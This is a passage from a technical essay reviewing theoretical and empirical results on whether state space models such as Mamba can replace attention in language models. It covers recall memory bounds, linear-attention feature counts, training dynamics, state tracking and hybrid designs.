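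In their only experiment on real data, Nishikawa and Suzuki took a small Hyena model that others had pretrained on DNA and fine-tuned it to sort sequences into two classes by biological role. They then chose 20 test sequences for which the model gave the correct class a probability of at least 0.95. In each, they repeatedly masked the base whose removal harmed the classification least. The model still classified the sequences correctly with most of the bases masked. When they masked the same positions in other sequences, accuracy fell as the number of masked bases grew. They conclude that the important positions vary between sequences and that the model finds them.

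The conclusion is plausible, but the test is easy to pass. As in Takakura and Suzuki's experiment with the zebra photographs, the search used the correct answer to choose what to hide, and here it also started from sequences on which the model was already confident. A mask fitted to one sequence would probably do worse on another even if the model used many bases, because the search relies on chance features of that sequence. Hyena also has a gate, which the networks in the ICLR theorems lack.

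## What the result says about choosing an architecture for language models

A developer can't tell from matching rates alone whether an SSM can replace attention in a language model. Nishikawa and Suzuki left four topics to later work: training, selective SSMs, the more restricted state matrices of most SSMs in use, and linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less computation and has a fixed-size memory.

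The restriction on the matrices may matter least. Practical SSMs usually have a diagonal A instead of the rotations in Nishikawa and Suzuki's construction. If the diagonal entries can be complex numbers, this loses nothing, because the entries e^(iθ) and e^(−iθ) together give weights of 2cos(θk) at distance k, the same oscillation as a rotation. *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* (Huang, Sarabia and colleagues, 2025) describes Mamba's multipliers as lying between 0 and 1. With such multipliers, the weights in a fixed filter can only fade with distance. A multiplier of 0.9999 still keeps 90% of a token's weight after a thousand steps, so the filter can add up tokens well enough. Isolating the token at one exact distance, which the regression proof relies on, is harder because fading curves overlap heavily.

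### How many features it takes to imitate attention

Linear attention replaces the weight exp(q·k/√d) with Φ(q)·Φ(k), the dot product of two feature vectors with M entries each. This is a sum of M products, like the one in Lemma 3.3. The computing resources needed depend on how large M has to be, and the lemmas behind the copying and recall theorems are incorrect on this point.

Nishikawa, Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Degrees of Freedom for Linear Attention*, gave an answer that depends on the data. They use a quantity from statistics called the degrees of freedom,

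N(λ) = Σᵢ σᵢ/(σᵢ + λ),

where λ sets the tolerated error and the σᵢ are the eigenvalues of the attention weights, viewed as an operator on the distribution of queries and keys. An eigenvalue far above λ counts as almost one, and an eigenvalue far below it as almost nothing. The required number of features is then proportional to N(λ) log N(λ), if one draws the features from the best distribution.

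Exact lookup needs many features. If there are V equally likely keys and each matches only itself, all V eigenvalues equal 1/V and N(λ) = V/(1 + λV). For 1,000 keys and λ = 0.0001, this is 909, nearly one feature per key, which agrees with the rank argument against Lemma F.5. Attention that treats similar keys alike has a few large eigenvalues and many tiny ones, so it needs far fewer features.

Real transformers contain both kinds of attention. Nishikawa and colleagues estimated the degrees of freedom of each layer from Wikipedia text and divided a fixed total number of features among the layers accordingly. In GPT-2, with an average of 64 features per layer, the second layer received 182 and the ninth 28. In Pythia-1B, with an average of 128, the first layer received 277 and the last 9. Degrees of freedom also varied widely within a layer. In GPT-2's first layer, one of the twelve attention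 heads had 150 and the other eleven had about 16 or fewer.

They then replaced the attention in both models with linear attention trained to imitate it. GPT-2's average score over seven benchmarks fell from 42.7% to at best 42.2%. Pythia-1B's fell from 42.8% to 41.2%, or to 40.1% if every layer received the same number of features. Random guessing would score about 36% on these benchmarks, so the losses are more significant than they look. None of the benchmarks tests whether a model can find a detail in a long text. The error bound is also an average over typical queries and keys, so it can be small even if the model gets a rare exact match wrong.

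### Recall in selective SSMs

Huang and colleagues showed that the influence of an old token on Mamba's state shrinks like exp(−c(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …)), where c is a fixed rate and each Δ is a step size computed from one of the later tokens. In a fixed-filter SSM every step is 1, so with c = 1, twenty later tokens reduce the influence to about two billionths of its original value. If Mamba learns to give filler tokens a step of 0.001, 98% of the influence remains after twenty of them.

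This solves the problem of fading, but the state still has limited room. Huang and colleagues constructed one-layer models for a version of associative recall with several queries. They covered Mamba, its successor Mamba-2, and a variant of Mamba that uses S4D, a fixed-filter SSM with a diagonal state matrix. For V pairs and a vocabulary of K words, the sizes in their theorems grow as follows, ignoring constants:

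| Model | Width | State numbers per coordinate | Total state |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D with a gate | V log K | 1 | V log K |
| Mamba | V + log K | V | V² + V log K |
| Mamba-2 | log V + log K | log V | (log V)² + log V · log K |

A fixed filter with a gate can therefore do associative recall, but its state grows in proportion to the number of pairs. The bound on state size in Theorem 3.2 of Nishikawa and Suzuki is only a power of a logarithm.

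The result for Mamba-2 cannot hold for large V as stated. For a given query, the model's output is linear in its state, so the counting argument against Theorem 3.2 applies here too, regardless of numerical precision. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, also proved that recall with high probability requires a total state of order V log K. Their analysis of a simplified linear Mamba shows how a smaller state fails. The layer adds up the products of each value with a compressed version of its key, and later multiplies the sum by the compressed query. Compressed vectors are only nearly perpendicular, so every wrong pair adds a small error. If keys overlap by 0.1 and values by 0.1, one wrong pair contributes 0.01, against 1 for the right one. The errors from a thousand wrong pairs typically add up to about 0.3, and at worst to about 10, which is large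 enough to obscure the answer.

The experiments of Huang and colleagues could not have shown this because they tested at most 32 keys, with values drawn from 128 words. Storing 32 such values takes 224 bits. At a width of 8, their Mamba-2 had about 220 numbers in its state, each of which can store many bits.

Koren and colleagues also showed that a state of order V log K is enough for recall with high probability, so the bound is tight up to a constant. When they projected the hidden state of a trained model back onto the vocabulary, they recovered the table of key-value pairs, which suggests that training finds this mechanism. They also predicted that the success rate of recall depends mainly on the total state divided by the number of pairs, and rises steeply once this ratio passes a threshold proportional to log K. Trained models followed the predicted curve, although fitting the full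 Mamba required adjusting a constant.

These memory bounds follow from how much information a state can hold. They don't depend on any conjecture about computation time, so a faster algorithm can't remove them.

In practice, SSMs may still be far from their memory limits. Ten thousand facts with answers from a vocabulary of 50,000 words amount to about 156,000 bits, which the 780,000 numbers in the state of Jelassi and colleagues' Mamba models could hold in principle. A transformer with the same width and number of layers would store almost a billion numbers for the 20,000 tokens of a text containing those facts. A good SSM could do with much less memory than that, but trained SSMs often retrieve badly long before their memory is full. *Exploring the Limitations of Mamba in COPY and CoT Reasoning* (2024) lists several such findings, including one by Park and colleagues that Mamba struggles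 to retrieve vectors in a recall task with several queries, which transformers handle easily.

### What gradient descent finds

Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics*, object that results such as Nishikawa and Suzuki's do not show whether training can find the networks they describe. They analysed gradient descent on a simplified Mamba block followed by a small feedforward network, trained to sort sequences into two classes. Each token is a noisy copy of one of several patterns, and in one version of the task the label depends on which of two patterns is more common. The gate learns to favour the relevant patterns, and the number of examples needed grows like 1/(α − α′)², where α is the share of tokens that support the correct label and α′ the share that support the wrong one. With shares of 30% and 20%, the model needs four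 times as many examples as with 30% and 10%.

In the other version, the label depends on which pattern occurs twice in close succession. The gate learns to suppress the filler, but each additional step between the two relevant tokens multiplies the bound on the number of examples by about four. This is probably because the gate starts training at ½, so the state loses half its content at every token and hardly any signal from distant tokens reaches the gradient. A trained selective SSM can retain information over long distances, but it may need a great deal of data to learn to do so.

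Both tasks resemble the easier part of Nishikawa and Suzuki's function class, because the model can recognise a relevant pattern from the token alone. In the full class, a token's importance can also depend on the tokens before it. Mamba's step size depends only on the layer's input at the current position, so information about earlier tokens has to come from the short convolution or from earlier layers. Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Selective State Space Models*, made the step size depend on the state, which summarises the earlier tokens. On a task that requires the model to find an earlier occurrence of a token and return what followed it, their model achieved near-perfect accuracy with about a hundredth of the parameters and training sequences of Mamba's SSM. The comparison covers only small synthetic tasks and images of handwritten digits, so it is unclear how much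 of the advantage would remain in a language model.

In *Generalization Error Analysis for Selective State-Space Models Through the Lens of Attention*, Honarpisheh, Bozdag and colleagues (2025) bounded how far the loss on new data can exceed the training loss for one selective SSM block. With m training sequences, the bound shrinks roughly like 1/√m. It also contains a factor that depends on ρ, a limit on how much of the state survives each step. For long sequences and ρ below 1, this factor approaches ρ/(1−ρ)², which is 90 for ρ = 0.9 and 9,900 for ρ = 0.99. The bound therefore loosens quickly as the memory gets longer, and above ρ = 1 it grows exponentially with sequence length. The result does not extend Nishikawa and Suzuki's regression theorem to Mamba, because it leaves out how closely the block can approximate the true function, which took up most of their proof.

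*Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (Oh, Huang and Suzuki, 2025) provides the most direct comparison with transformers. It considers prompts made up of example pairs (x, y) and a new x, where y is a polynomial of the component of x along one hidden direction. This direction changes from prompt to prompt but always lies in the same r-dimensional space. After pretraining, the number of examples Mamba needs in the prompt grows as a power of r, with an exponent of at most 6, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the degree of the polynomial. Transformers with ordinary attention have a similar guarantee, while the exponent in the known guarantee for linear attention grows with the degree. Mamba's advantage over linear attention comes from its gate, which applies a nonlinear function to the y values.

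The proof uses a much simplified model in which the gate's parameters are fixed, the Mamba layer takes a single gradient step, and forgetting is negligible. When Oh and colleagues also trained standard models of similar size, Mamba and a GPT-2 transformer had comparable errors. Cutting the pretraining prompts from 64 examples to 16 made the transformer's error much larger but hardly changed Mamba's.

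The contrast with copying, where Mamba needed far more training examples than transformers, makes sense because the two tasks have different memory requirements. A model can estimate a hidden direction by keeping a weighted sum over the examples and discarding the individual pairs, but to copy a string it has to keep every letter.

### State tracking

In 2024, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal described a separate limit in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, SSMs with a fixed number of layers cannot track certain kinds of state, such as the order of several objects after a series of swaps, through arbitrarily long sequences. Transformers share this limit, so it is not a reason to prefer attention. In the same year, Sarrof and colleagues compared the two architectures on formal languages and found overlapping but distinct strengths.

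Part of the limit depends on a design choice, as Grazzi and colleagues argued in 2025 in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. A model can track whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones with a single state number if it multiplies that number by −1 at every one and leaves it unchanged at every zero. Mamba's multipliers are never negative, so its state cannot change sign in this way.

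### When equal rates carry over to a language model

The inference that equal rates make the architectures interchangeable is most plausible for tasks where few tokens matter and the model can recognise them as it reads, such as filtering abusive messages. For these tasks, the matching rates, the gates that learn to ignore filler and the results on learning from prompts all support this inference. An SSM is then a reasonable first choice if the inputs are long, but a developer should still compare trained models because the logarithmic factors are large and the proof has gaps.

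Language models, however, often receive the question after the text, as in the example about Bob. A user pastes in a contract and then asks about one clause, or a programmer asks for the exact name of a variable defined thousands of lines earlier. Nishikawa and Suzuki's rate therefore does not cover these tasks, and the memory bounds apply in full. Putting the question first would help, but in a conversation the question is rarely known in advance.

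A hybrid model, which mixes attention layers with SSM layers, avoids the memory bound because its attention layers still store keys and values for every token. If 3 of 24 layers use attention, this store is an eighth the size of that in a full transformer of the same width, although it still grows with the text. The theorems don't determine how many attention layers are enough. The degrees of freedom that Nishikawa and colleagues measured might be a starting point, since they suggest keeping attention in the layers where imitating it takes the most features. But these counts came from ordinary Wikipedia text, and a layer that matters mainly for rare exact lookups could easily seem dispensable on average.
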